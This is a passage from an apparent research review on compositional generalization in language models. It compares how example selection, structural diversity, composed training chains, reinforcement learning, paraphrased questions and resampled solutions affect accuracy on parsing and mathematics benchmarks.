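Larger models did not solve the problem at first. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models of up to 62 billion parameters and found that accuracy on new combinations mostly stayed flat or fell as size increased. Larger fine-tuned models were more likely to repeat patterns from training. For example, when asked to schedule a meeting "with my team", a small model correctly looked up the team's members, while one with 11 billion parameters created an event called "Team Meeting". Models that only read examples in a prompt, without further training, improved with size, up to 540 billion parameters, but were usually still less accurate than much smaller fine-tuned models.

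Coverage also mattered in prompts. In *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022) gave Codex, an OpenAI model for code, 24 solved examples before each question. On requests that combined two domains, it scored 50.3% with the examples most similar to the question and 73.5% with examples chosen to cover the parts its program was likely to need. Choosing examples only to differ from one another raised the score to 59.7%, less than half as large a gain. The coverage method used a second model to predict the needed parts. When the pool had no cross-domain examples to train that model on, accuracy was only 0.3%, compared with 40.7% when the researchers supplied the true parts.

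Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, selected examples without needing programs, by measuring how well the examples covered the words of the question in context. For a request to meet Jim and his manager, ranking by similarity can return near-paraphrases about meeting Jim, none of which shows how to look up a manager. Their method chose a less similar example that showed this. With Codex, it scored about 17 points higher on average than selection by similarity on tests of new combinations.

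Yao and Koller (2024), in *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization*, generated programs from a grammar in which all the alternatives at each choice were equally likely, and used a model to write the matching sentences. On COGS, a test of unfamiliar sentence structures, this raised accuracy from 91.0% to 95.9%, compared with 92.9% when the grammar used the rule frequencies of the original training set. On long commands in another test, SCAN, accuracy rose from 4.4% to 60.5%, but this gain is misleading because the added data contained every program in the test. On a third test, CFQ, the weighting of the grammar made almost no difference.

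The most direct comparison of surface and structural variety is in Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo's *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026). They trained small transformers on sentences in which phrases like "a cat on a mat" appeared only as objects, then tested them on sentences with such phrases as subjects. Adding 60% more sentences by swapping words left accuracy at about 2%. Adding other kinds of noun phrase, such as "a dog eating a bone" and "a mouse that walked", raised it to 69.3%. The word-swapped set was as large as the largest structurally varied one, so size does not explain the difference.

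The tested structure was still absent from training, so the models must have generalized from other structures that can fill the same role. Moisio and colleagues also found that adding variety can lower accuracy. In a separate experiment with roughly constant data size, they added 90 kinds of verb phrase to a set that already had many verbs. Accuracy on an unfamiliar verb fell from 93% to 76%, probably because the model saw fewer examples of each structure.

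Selection by structure still helps models with billions of parameters, but less. Cai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *COAL-SQL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write queries in SQL, the standard database language. They started with 3,000 examples and repeatedly selected the query structure least like any they already had. A stronger model wrote a new example for each of 3,500 structures. They compared this with random selection from the same pool, keeping the rest of the training procedure the same.

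| Test | Structures chosen for coverage | Structures chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD (source of the training databases) | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| Spider | 85.3% | 83.4% |
| Scientific databases | 53.9% | 49.8% |

The gap on BIRD amounts to about 8 of 1,534 questions. It is proportionally wider on the scientific databases, but that is about 12 questions on a test of only 299. The full system also slightly outscored OmniSQL on BIRD, with about 12,600 training examples compared with OmniSQL's 2.5 million. That resembles the earlier 200-fold saving, but the two systems used different training methods, and OmniSQL did better on Spider. *RingSQL* (2026) also reports a benefit from structural breadth. At 4,000 training examples, combining broad query generators with templates for specific complex queries worked better than using either alone.

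### How far the evidence extends to worked solutions

A parser gives each program a definite tree, but nothing comparable exists for solutions written in ordinary language. James's calculation, 5 × 4 × 5.50, could count as one step or two. Finding the weight of several packs and finding their price could count as the same skill or as different ones. Researchers measuring diversity in mathematical training data therefore have to use rougher substitutes.

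The tasks also differ in how much the wording reveals about the solution. A request such as "how many hotels allow pets" mentions nearly every operation in its program. A mathematical problem often gives no hint of the step that solves it, so a model trained on every necessary step may still fail to choose the right one.

These algorithms also select whole examples, each a request paired with its program. They do not turn subtrees into separate questions, and they cannot add structures that the pool lacks. Their success supports choosing a broad range of problems, but it does not show that dividing those problems into subproblems would help.

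In *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Xu and Wang (2025) came closer to testing the value of separate parts. They gave models from 2024 an unfamiliar formal language with ten functions. Each prompt contained three worked examples that together used every function needed for the question. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 81.4% of the questions correctly, and 94.7% when the prompt also included a minimal example of each function. The gain across five models ranged from about 8 to 19 percentage points, which suggests that the models were better at combining functions they had seen separately than at working out each function from longer programs. But the minimal examples made the prompts longer, and Xu and Wang did not test whether adding the same number of full programs would help as much.

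## Training on single steps and testing on longer chains

To test whether a model can learn from separate steps, researchers invent tasks whose steps they know completely. They can then decide which steps the model sees alone, which it sees in chains, and which combinations it never sees. If two training sets differ only in these choices, any reliable difference in accuracy must come from them. Most models in these experiments have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026.

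### Five operations on strings of symbols

Liang and colleagues tested their risk bound on an artificial task called Atom-Task. Each problem gives a string of Greek letters and a list of operations to apply in order. Reverse turns the string around, Substitute swaps letters within fixed pairs (α with β, γ with δ, ε with ω), Duplicate doubles every letter, Deduplicate removes consecutive repeats, and Rotate moves the first letter to the end. For example, applying Duplicate, Reverse and Substitute to αγ gives ααγγ, then γγαα, then δδββ. Each step of a written solution gives the current string, the new string and the remaining operations.

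They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-4B model separately on each of three training sets and tested each resulting model on 500 new problems of each length. Each set contains about 5,000 steps, so all three models got about the same amount of training on the operations.

| Training set | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 single steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
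| 1,666 three-step chains | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 833 three-step and 500 five-step chains | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |

Training on single steps was enough for most short chains but not for long ones. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, a model that solves 91.8% of three-step problems would solve 0.918³, or 77%, of nine-step problems. It solved 22.3%, so it must have made more mistakes per step in the longer chains. One likely reason is that a model trained on single steps has never seen a list with operations left over. Repeated duplication can also produce longer strings than any in the training set. The discrepancy term in the risk bound covers both mismatches.

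The model learned far more per step from composed examples. Trained on a tenth of the three-step set, about 167 chains, it solved 91.9% of three-step problems and 58.7% of seven-step problems. Training on 5,000 single steps gave the same accuracy on the three-step problems but was 22 points worse on the seven-step ones. The five-step chains in the third set also helped, even though each uses at most two different operations and so adds more length than variety.

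The scores for three-step training match those that Liang and colleagues report elsewhere for prompts with one worked example. Without the example, accuracy on seven-step problems was 82.5%. If the model trained on single steps also had a worked example in its prompt, even its 22.3% score may come partly from seeing a composed solution. Writing out the steps was essential. With every training set, models trained to give only the final string solved less than 6% of nine-step problems.

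A fourth kind of training set tests whether every operation has to appear in the training chains. It contains 4,000 single steps, 600 three-step chains and 400 five-step chains, and one operation appears only in the single steps. Nine-step accuracy ranged from 66.7% when that operation was Duplicate to 87.1% when it was Reverse. If the test draws the five operations equally often, about 87% of nine-step problems contain the one missing from the training chains, so even the weakest model must have solved at least three-fifths of those problems. A model can therefore learn to chain some operations and apply that skill to another it has practised only in single steps.

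Accuracy on longer chains depended partly on whether the solutions tracked the input and the remaining operations. Without this tracking, average accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems, but from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems. Results for single operations varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points for Substitute.

Random damage to the training data did almost no harm. When Liang and colleagues altered or deleted two of the four parts of a step, in up to a fifth of all steps, accuracy on seven-step chains after training on three-step chains stayed near 91%. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses imperfect worked solutions, but a language model that writes subproblems will tend to repeat its mistakes, and a learner can pick up repeated mistakes much more easily than random noise.

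### Isolated skills under reinforcement learning

Reverse and Rotate are ordinary words, so Qwen3-4B could probably carry them out to some extent before training. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*. They used 24 string functions, which they call skills, with names such as f₇. The prompt never defines these functions, so the model has to learn what each one does from training. They also defined ten routing mechanisms, which determine what input each function receives. For example, the third function in a chain may take only the first result, or the first and second results joined together.

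Kong and colleagues used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on compositions of three functions. They then gave it 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or three-function compositions. On unseen compositions of four functions, accuracy was 4.8% before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after training on single functions and 42.6% after training on compositions. The comparison is not quite even, since each composition gives practice at three functions instead of one.

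He, Li and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that practice is not the main reason in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They tested models on operations on data structures, which are ways of organizing data in a program, such as arrays and search trees. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single insertions and deletions and another on sequences of them, for the same number of training steps. Problem sizes ran from 5 to 10 in training and up to 30 in the test. Training on single operations improved single operations but did little or nothing for mixed sequences, while training on sequences improved both. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

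Their hardest task was to build a segment tree, which requires working through several branches and merging their results. All versions of the model carried out the single steps almost perfectly, so more practice at those steps could not have helped much. Yet as the problems grew, the version trained on single steps quickly fell to near zero on the whole task. The version trained on whole problems did much better, although it also declined steeply.

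Kong and colleagues then removed 8 of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning data, and accuracy on problems that used those functions stayed low. SFT had already covered these functions, so the experiment concerns only what reinforcement learning has to include. Putting them back as single-function problems partly recovered accuracy, but not on deeper compositions. Putting them back inside compositions recovered much more. The ranking was the same after 1,000 training steps.

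Routing followed the same pattern. Accuracy fell when Kong and colleagues removed one routing mechanism, and compositions containing that mechanism largely restored accuracy. Short compositions worked better than deep ones, perhaps because they show more clearly what the mechanism does. An added example may therefore need to show how a step connects to others, but it does not have to be as long as the target problem.

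These results conflict with those of Atom-Task, where a model could use an operation in long chains after practising it only alone. The difference between SFT and reinforcement learning probably does not explain the conflict, because Kong and colleagues also tried adding the isolated functions during SFT and saw almost no benefit. The format of the problems is a more likely cause. In Atom-Task, every operation takes one string and returns one string, and the solution always lists what remains to be done, so an operation missing from the training chains fits wherever the other four do. Kong and colleagues' functions can receive their inputs in several ways, and the solutions they train on have no fixed layout. An experiment that kept the functions the same and changed only the format could show whether format is the cause.

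Kong and colleagues' theory suggests the same. They prove that, under their assumptions, a model can correctly combine known parts in a new problem if its training data contains every local combination the problem needs, meaning each choice together with the neighbouring choices it has to fit. This is stricter than requiring each step to appear somewhere in the data, but much weaker than requiring the whole solution to appear. In Atom-Task the neighbouring choices always look alike, so examples with other operations may already meet the condition.

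### How many composed examples are enough

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used questions about invented people to study two skills, recalling facts from biographies in the training data and reading new facts in the prompt. Composed questions require both. For example, a prompt might state that Amina Khan is the new chief editor of a magazine and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner. The model has to find Khan's name in the prompt and recall from training who her partner is.

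The practice questions for each skill already link two to five facts, even though the paper's title describes the skills as atomic. A model that has learned both skills separately has therefore had plenty of practice following chains. The test adds only chains that switch between memory and the prompt, so the experiment does not test whether training on single steps is enough.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-1.5B on three kinds of composed question. Some follow a familiar sequence of relations, such as business partner and then occupation, but concern new people. Others put familiar relations in a new sequence. The hardest include a relation that no training question used.

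| Training | Familiar sequence | New sequence | Unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning, both on separate skills | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| SFT on composed questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| SFT on separate skills and composed questions together | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |
| SFT on separate skills, then reinforcement learning on 12,800 composed questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |

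A model trained on the separate skills did not combine them well, and reinforcement learning on those skills barely helped. But once a model had both skills, as few as 50 composed questions clearly improved it, whether through SFT or reinforcement learning. With 12,800 composed questions, or 7% of the full set, its average over the three tests equalled that of SFT on all 181,000. Compared with SFT on the full set, it scored 15 to 17 points lower on questions with familiar relations and 32 points higher on questions with an unfamiliar one.

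Other work suggests that a few composed examples may be necessary. *Select and Improve* (2026) uses chains of short problems in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts greatly improved a model whose SFT data had included two-part chains. It did not help a model whose SFT data had no such chains, even though that model could solve the individual parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with a 2025 finding by Lifan Yuan and colleagues that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose skills it already has.

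A formula from Kong and colleagues may explain both results. Suppose a model does something useful, such as passing an intermediate result to the right place, in a share p of its attempts. It succeeds with probability a when it does so and b when it does not, and with probability S overall. Among successful attempts, the share that contain the useful action is higher than p by

p(1 − p)(a − b) / S

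If p is 10%, a is 60% and b is 5%, then S is 10.5% and the increase is about 47 points. The useful action occurs in 57% of successful attempts, so rewarding success strongly reinforces it. If the model never takes the action, p and the increase are both zero, however long training lasts. A few two-part chains during SFT may be enough to raise p above zero. A model that already chains steps occasionally because of earlier training might not need them.

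Training a model on short compositions seems to help it solve longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on data that included joined pairs of mathematical questions solved 69.4% of problems made by joining three questions, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original questions.

Training on many compositions does not make up for skills missing from the SFT data. In another experiment, Kong and colleagues divided 131,000 compositions of two or three functions between SFT and reinforcement learning. When they left four functions out of the SFT data but still used all 24 in reinforcement learning, final accuracy on unseen three-function compositions fell from 55% to 36%. Accuracy on compositions from the training set fell only from 98% to 96%, so a test of familiar combinations would have shown almost none of this loss.

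### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In experiments by Cheng, Yin and colleagues, most of the improvement on unfamiliar relations came from the mixture of data rather than the training method, although they conclude that SFT on composed questions leads to memorization and that reinforcement learning produces generalization. Adding the separate skills to the composed questions in SFT raised accuracy on unfamiliar relations from 18.4% to 43.3% without reinforcement learning. Their preferred recipe scored 7.6 points higher than this SFT mixture on those questions, but 7.0 points lower on familiar sequences.

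The training method still had some effect. Starting from the same model with the same 12,800 composed questions, reinforcement learning reached more than twice the accuracy of further SFT on unfamiliar relations, while SFT did best on familiar sequences. Reinforcement learning uses more computation because it makes many attempts at each question, but it also changed the kind of mistake the model made. Before reinforcement learning, 86% of the first errors in the examined failures were on facts in the prompt, typically early in the chain. Afterwards, 70% were on facts the model had to recall, typically near the end.

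It is less clear that models have to learn separate skills first. Over three runs, Cheng, Yin and colleagues compared two models that both finished with reinforcement learning on composed questions. SFT had covered the separate skills for one model and composed questions for the other. The first scored 48.8% on unfamiliar relations and the second 31.5%. On new sequences of familiar relations, the most direct test of compositional generalization, they scored 66.3% and 67.5%. Llama-3.2-1B did better on new sequences after starting with composed questions (71.5%) than after starting with separate skills (58.8%). So learning the skills separately was important for handling an unfamiliar relation, but not in general for rearranging familiar ones. Long chains may be an exception. On new sequences of five relations, which were rare in training, the original model scored 66.7% after learning the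 skills separately and 46.7% after starting with composed questions.

Reinforcement learning may create a new ability or only make existing solutions more frequent. Cheng, Yin and colleagues compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. For the model that started with separate skills, the improvement remained at 512 attempts per question. For the model that started with composed questions, the SFT version caught up at about 32 attempts. They interpret the first result as evidence of a new ability. It shows that the SFT model finds the right solutions very rarely, but not that it never finds them, and Kong and colleagues' formula requires it to find them sometimes.

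In Kong and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 22% to 55% on unseen three-function compositions and from 83% to 98% on seen ones. The benefit on unseen compositions was greatest when the two training stages used entirely different compositions and smallest when SFT had already covered all the compositions in the second stage, so some of the gain in the best case may come from seeing more compositions. Isolating the contribution of reinforcement learning would require training a model on the same extra compositions with SFT alone.

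He and colleagues trained a model with SFT on program-generated solutions to their data-structure tasks. It did well at the trained sizes but much worse on larger problems, where reinforcement learning did better. In Atom-Task, by contrast, SFT on three-step chains alone reached 79.3% on nine-step problems. Both tests used problems up to three times the largest training size, so SFT can extend a procedure that far on at least some tasks.

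A new combination can be hard because of its structure as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model trained with reinforcement learning and no SFT generalized to more numbers and to new shapes of expression. But among expressions of the same depth, it still struggled with those that had most of their operations on the right-hand side. A training set can therefore cover every operation and the right number of steps and still leave the model weak on some arrangements of those steps.

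### Two mathematical skills in one problem

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used problems closer to ordinary mathematics. They wrote programs that generate 40 types of problem, including matrix ranks, polynomial roots and counting puzzles. For each test of composition, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 problems of each of two types, then tested it on problems that require the skills from both types. They chose problems that can't be solved by simply applying one skill after the other.

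The model learned most of the separate skills well. For instance, accuracy on a geometry task about rotating polygons started at 13% and rose by nearly 70 points. On problems that combined these skills, accuracy usually rose by 6 points or less. Training transferred better to harder problems of the same type. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained difficulty and by 53 points at the next level.

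One of the combinations shows how hard it is to say what a skill contains. The training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two integers and for the real roots of a polynomial. A test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These equal (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. This factor has no real roots, and the only real roots of the two polynomials are 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second, so a model that looks for shared real roots finds none. It has to look for shared factors, which neither training task requires. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement on this combination, which could be because the model lacked this step or because it failed to combine steps it knew.

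For the two combinations with the largest gains, Sun and colleagues also replaced one or both training skills with other mathematical skills and kept the test the same.

| Skills in the test | Before training | Both skills trained | One skill replaced | Both skills replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of rearrangements; matrix rank | 30% | 38% | 35% or 29% | 12% |
| Polygon rotation; pattern matching | 5% | 20% | 10% or 7% | 2% |

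Every version of the model received reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the pattern suggests that the relevant skills contributed more than general practice did. But each test has only 20 to 50 problems, so the rise from 30% to 38% is a difference of at most four problems. The smaller differences between columns could easily be due to chance.

In OMEGA, as in all the artificial tasks, researchers decide in advance what the steps are. This control lets them identify causes, but it also means they don't have to find a good decomposition. None of these experiments can show that real mathematics divides into a short list of known steps, or that two people would draw up the same list. Liang and colleagues did test their ideas on GSM8K, after training on 30,000 examples from the MetaMath collection. Accuracy hardly changed when they chose examples that differed from GSM8K in topic, number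 of steps or size of answer. However, MetaMath consists largely of rewritten GSM8K training problems, so even these examples probably contained most of the steps needed for the test.

Kong and colleagues tried to extract a list of skills from real solutions. They collected answers to 643 math problems from Qwen3-4B and from a version with further training in reasoning, then had a stronger language model compile the list and label every solution with skills from it. The reasoning version used more distinct sequences of two or three skills, as their theory predicts. But reasoning models usually write longer solutions, which contain more sequences anyway, and a finer or coarser list of skills could change the counts.

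## Fine-tuning experiments with paraphrases, resampled solutions and new questions

Real mathematical problems have no agreed list of steps, so most fine-tuning studies vary things that are easier to count, such as wordings, solutions and questions. Subproblems are worth the extra effort only if they improve results more than these simpler additions do. The simpler additions brought large gains, but part of those gains came from the model that wrote the solutions rather than the kind of example added.

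### Rewordings and resampled solutions in 2023

Zheng Yuan and colleagues introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) in 2023. According to *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, a model trains on the original solutions, generates new solutions to the same questions, and then trains on those that reach the correct answer. RFT is thus a form of resampling that doesn't use a separate teacher model. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2 scored 41.6% on GSM8K after ordinary SFT and 50.3% after RFT. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the scores were 50.0% and 54.8%.

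The 395,000 examples in MetaMath consist of 155,000 resampled solutions, 130,000 rephrased questions and 110,000 backward questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote all the solutions. Llama-2-7B reached 66.5% on GSM8K and 19.8% on MATH after training on the whole collection. Yu and colleagues also trained it on parts of the collection, each derived from only one of the two datasets.

| Training data | GSM8K examples | GSM8K accuracy | MATH examples | MATH accuracy |
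|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 7,473 | 41.6% | 7,500 | 4.7% |
| Resampled solutions | 80,000 | 59.6% | 75,000 | 12.9% |
| Rephrased questions | 80,000 | 59.7% | 50,000 | 12.4% |
| Both | 160,000 | 60.6% | 125,000 | 15.3% |
| Both, plus backward questions | 240,000 | 64.4% | 155,000 | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, fine-tuning on 80,000 rephrased questions did no better than fine-tuning on 80,000 resampled solutions. Each rephrased question came with a newly generated solution, so the new wording seems to have added almost nothing beyond the effect of resampling. On MATH, the rephrased questions did nearly as well with a third fewer examples, so rewording may have helped slightly there.

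Backward questions raised accuracy further, but they also enlarged the training set. A second experiment kept the size equal by always adding 20,000 examples to the same 80,000 resampled solutions. More resampled solutions raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.1 points, rephrased questions raised it by 0.4, and two kinds of backward question raised it by 2.3 and 2.6. The GSM8K test consists of ordinary forward questions, so practice at solving for an unknown must have carried over to them. Yu and colleagues' diversity score had a correlation of 0.97 with the gain in accuracy, but this is based on only four kinds of data.

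Much of the gain from resampling came from replacing human-written solutions with generated ones rather than from adding more solutions. When Yu and colleagues trained on a set of correct GPT-3.5-Turbo solutions no larger than the original training set, accuracy was 52.2%, compared with 41.6% for the original solutions. That difference makes up 10.6 of the 18 points gained with 80,000 resampled solutions. The generated solutions may have been easier to learn from, since the MetaMath text was much more predictable to Llama-2 than the original GSM8K solutions.

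Even fine-tuning on 7,473 generated solutions with wrong answers gave 43.6%, slightly more than the originals. One was for a question about how many 4-ounce hamburgers it takes to beat last year's contest winner, who ate 84 ounces. It correctly divides 84 by 4 but gives 21 as the answer instead of 22. Yu and colleagues suggest that models learn from the correct steps in such solutions. That would support the idea that parts of a solution are valuable by themselves, although these solutions also had the advantage of GPT-3.5-Turbo's style.

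More data could also hurt accuracy. Adding about 47,000 RFT examples to sets of 20,000 to 100,000 MetaMath examples lowered it at every size. The RFT solutions came from weaker models, so they may have reduced the overall quality of the training data.

### From rewritten questions to long solutions by reasoning models

By 2025, researchers were mostly training small models on long solutions written by reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build such training sets. In most, they fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and measured its average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

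They first compared sources of questions, with DeepSeek-R1 writing every solution. MetaMath's questions ranked 19th of 22 mathematical sources, with an average of 48.4% on the mathematical tests. MetaMath-style rewrites of questions from NuminaMath, a large collection that includes many competition problems, ranked fifth with 56.3%. With the same kind of rewriting, then, the choice of original problems still mattered a great deal. Training on unmodified NuminaMath questions gave 58.5%, so rewriting had no visible benefit when enough original questions were available.

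Model-written questions can still be useful. The best mathematical source, at 58.8%, also consisted of generated questions, but these were new problems rather than rewordings. Guha and colleagues found no consistent advantage for human-written questions over generated ones.

### More questions or more solutions

In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how much additional questions help when the training set stays the same size. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Base on 256,000 question-solution pairs from the MATH training set, varying the number of different questions from 1,000 (about 256 solutions each) to 6,500 (about 39 each). Accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems was 10.5 points higher with 6,500 questions than with 1,000.

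All the solutions came from the same teacher and their total number was fixed, so neither can explain the difference. But a new question usually brings new wording, new topics and new combinations of steps at once. Another training set with 1,000 questions, each worded six or seven ways, would have shown how much of the gain came from wording.

Toshniwal and colleagues then built a much larger collection of 14 million pairs covering about 600,000 different questions. To generate new questions, they showed a language model five examples, each pairing an original question with a similar new one. They sampled 32 solutions to each new question and treated the most common answer as correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Base scored 67.8% on MATH after training on this collection, compared with 51.9% for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Accuracy was still rising at 14 million pairs, but the larger sets also contained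 more solutions, so the final score does not isolate the effect of new questions.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tried to estimate both effects at once. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven sets of mathematical and programming problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The smallest set had 36,000 examples and the largest 2.2 million. They fitted the equation

z = a·log₂(x) + b·log₂(y) + c

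where z is average accuracy on two AIME contests and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, x is the number of different questions, and y is the number of solutions per question. The estimates were 4.83 for a and 2.64 for b, which suggests that new questions are more valuable.

The coefficients 4.83 and 2.64 are gains per standard deviation, not per doubling, because Liu and colleagues rescaled both logarithms to have the same spread before fitting the equation. From the smallest set to the largest, the number of questions increased about elevenfold and the number of solutions per question about sixfold. If the number of questions also had the wider spread across all seven sets, the two gains per doubling were closer together than the coefficients are.

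The estimates are also fragile. An equation with three adjustable parameters will often fit seven points closely, so the reported R² of 0.989 is weak evidence. The first four sets had only one solution per question, and the fifth increased both quantities, so it is hard to attribute the later gains to either one.

Comparing the last two sets better shows the effect of extra solutions, because they contain a similar number of questions. The last has nearly twice as many solutions per question, and Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 41.3% to 49.3%. More solutions therefore helped when the size of the training set was not limited. Liu and colleagues recommend adding solutions once new questions become hard to find.

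Guha and colleagues tested the same choice with the total fixed at 31,600 examples. They also varied how strictly they removed duplicate questions. The table gives average accuracy on the math tests after training on math questions.

| Removal of duplicates | 1 solution per question | 4 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 64.6% | 55.4% |
| Exact duplicates only | 66.0% | 62.6% | 63.6% |
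| Near-duplicates as well | 60.6% | 60.6% | 61.1% |

Guha and colleagues write that four solutions per question worked best for mathematics after exact duplicates were removed, but one solution scored highest in their full results. Going from one solution to sixteen cut the number of different questions from 31,600 to about 1,975 and lowered the score by only 2.4 points. The standard errors were 1.0 and 1.3 points, so this drop may be due to chance. Four of the other results have standard errors of about 4 points, so their ranking is unreliable. For science questions, also with exact duplicates removed, training on sixteen solutions per question gave 49.7% on the science tests, compared with 47.5% for one.

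The final dataset has sixteen solutions per question because this produces far more examples from a limited supply of questions. Each extra solution was at best about as useful as an example with a new question.

### Why the findings conflict less than they seem to

Guha and colleagues cut the number of questions sixteenfold with little harm, whereas a 6.5-fold cut lowered the score by 10.5 points in the experiments by Toshniwal and colleagues. The most likely reason for the difference is the number of solutions per question. Sixteen may still add useful variety, but 256 probably repeat one another. This fits what Chan and colleagues found, that new questions become more effective than resampling as the budget grows.

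The solutions also differed in length. Those of Toshniwal and colleagues averaged 237 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1's often run to thousands. A long solution can contain several attempts and checks, so a model may already see more than one way to proceed from a single question. None of these experiments varied length separately.

| Study | Kept the same | Changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshniwal and colleagues | 256,000 examples | 1,000 to 6,500 questions | +10.5 points on MATH |
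| Guha and colleagues | 31,600 examples | about 1,975 to 31,600 questions | +2.4 points on mathematical tests |
| Liu and colleagues | roughly the same questions | nearly twice as many solutions | +8.0 points on AIME 2025 |
| Guha and colleagues | 31,600 examples | 1 to 16 sources of questions | −9.8 points on mathematical tests |

The last row is not good evidence against diverse questions, because it varies the number of sources, and one large source can contain hundreds of thousands of different problems. Guha and colleagues also added sources in order of their earlier scores, best first, so every increase in variety brought in weaker material.

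Their results for individual sources let us estimate the effect of mixing itself. If only the quality of the sources mattered, a mixture's score would be close to the average score of its sources used alone.

| Sources mixed | Mathematics: mixture | Mathematics: average of sources alone | Programming: mixture | Programming: average of sources alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 58.8% | 23.1% | 25.3% |
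| 2 | 55.9% | 58.7% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| 4 | 56.0% | 57.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| 8 | 54.8% | 56.6% | 21.8% | 21.0% |
| 16 | 50.3% | 54.4% | 20.8% | 17.8% |

In programming, the mixture of sixteen sources scored 3 points above the average score of its sources, so variety seems to have helped, though not enough to make up for the weaker ones. In mathematics, the mixture scored 4 points below that average. The first row compares two runs on what should be the same source, and they differ by 1 or 2 points. The evidence therefore supports choosing good sources but does not show whether mixing equally good ones would help.

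### Teachers, solution length and mistakes

Changing the kind of example often also changes which model writes it, and the choice of model can matter as much as the kind of example. Toshniwal and colleagues compared solutions from two models, using datasets with the same questions and the same number of solutions to each. Llama-3.1-8B-Base scored 30.1% on held-out MATH problems after training on its own solutions and 37.9% after training on solutions by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The smaller model more often reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning, which probably explains some of the gap.

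A more accurate model is not always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues got 71.6% on the mathematical tests when they fine-tuned on solutions by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and 64.8% when they used solutions by DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scores higher on several of those tests. Researchers who take resampled solutions from one model and subproblems from another could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of decomposition.

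Longer solutions can lower or raise accuracy, depending on whether the extra length comes from the format or the question. Toshniwal and colleagues compared two solution formats on the same questions and found that solutions averaging 237 tokens gave 44.5% accuracy, while a wordier format averaging 331 tokens gave 40.6%. Guha and colleagues found that choosing the questions to which a language model gave the longest answers raised accuracy on the mathematical tests to 66.0%, compared with 56.6% for questions chosen at random. Extra length within a solution may be padding, while a question that needs a long answer probably needs more steps. The longer answers also provide more text to train on.

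Moderate numbers of mistakes in the training data had little effect on accuracy. Toshniwal and colleagues used four different filters to remove between 6% and 12% of their solutions, and none clearly improved accuracy. They then deliberately added solutions with wrong answers, which had little or no effect at shares of up to 20% in sets of at least 256,000 examples. Accuracy remained strong even when 40% of the examples paired a correct solution with the wrong question.

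Filtering did not help Guha and colleagues either. Checking mathematical solutions with a GPT model gave 61.4%, while keeping the same number at random gave 64.8%. A filter may remove long solutions to hard problems along with the faulty ones, which could cancel its benefit.

Some mistakes in model-written subproblems may therefore be tolerable in SFT. They are riskier in reinforcement learning, where a wrong reference answer can lead to incorrect attempts being rewarded. Liu and colleagues call for answers that are as accurate as possible at that stage.

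### Choosing problems by the skills they need

None of these studies measured structural coverage directly. Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) came closer in *SPARQ*, where a language model labelled each problem with up to three skills used to solve it, such as algebra and the pigeonhole principle. The labels covered the 100 most common skills in the MATH training set.

They began by generating new problems from the 7,500 in that set. Google's Gemma-2-9B, already fine-tuned on MATH, attempted each one 16 times. They kept the problems that the model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, and trained it on its own successful solutions. They rated harder problems as higher quality.

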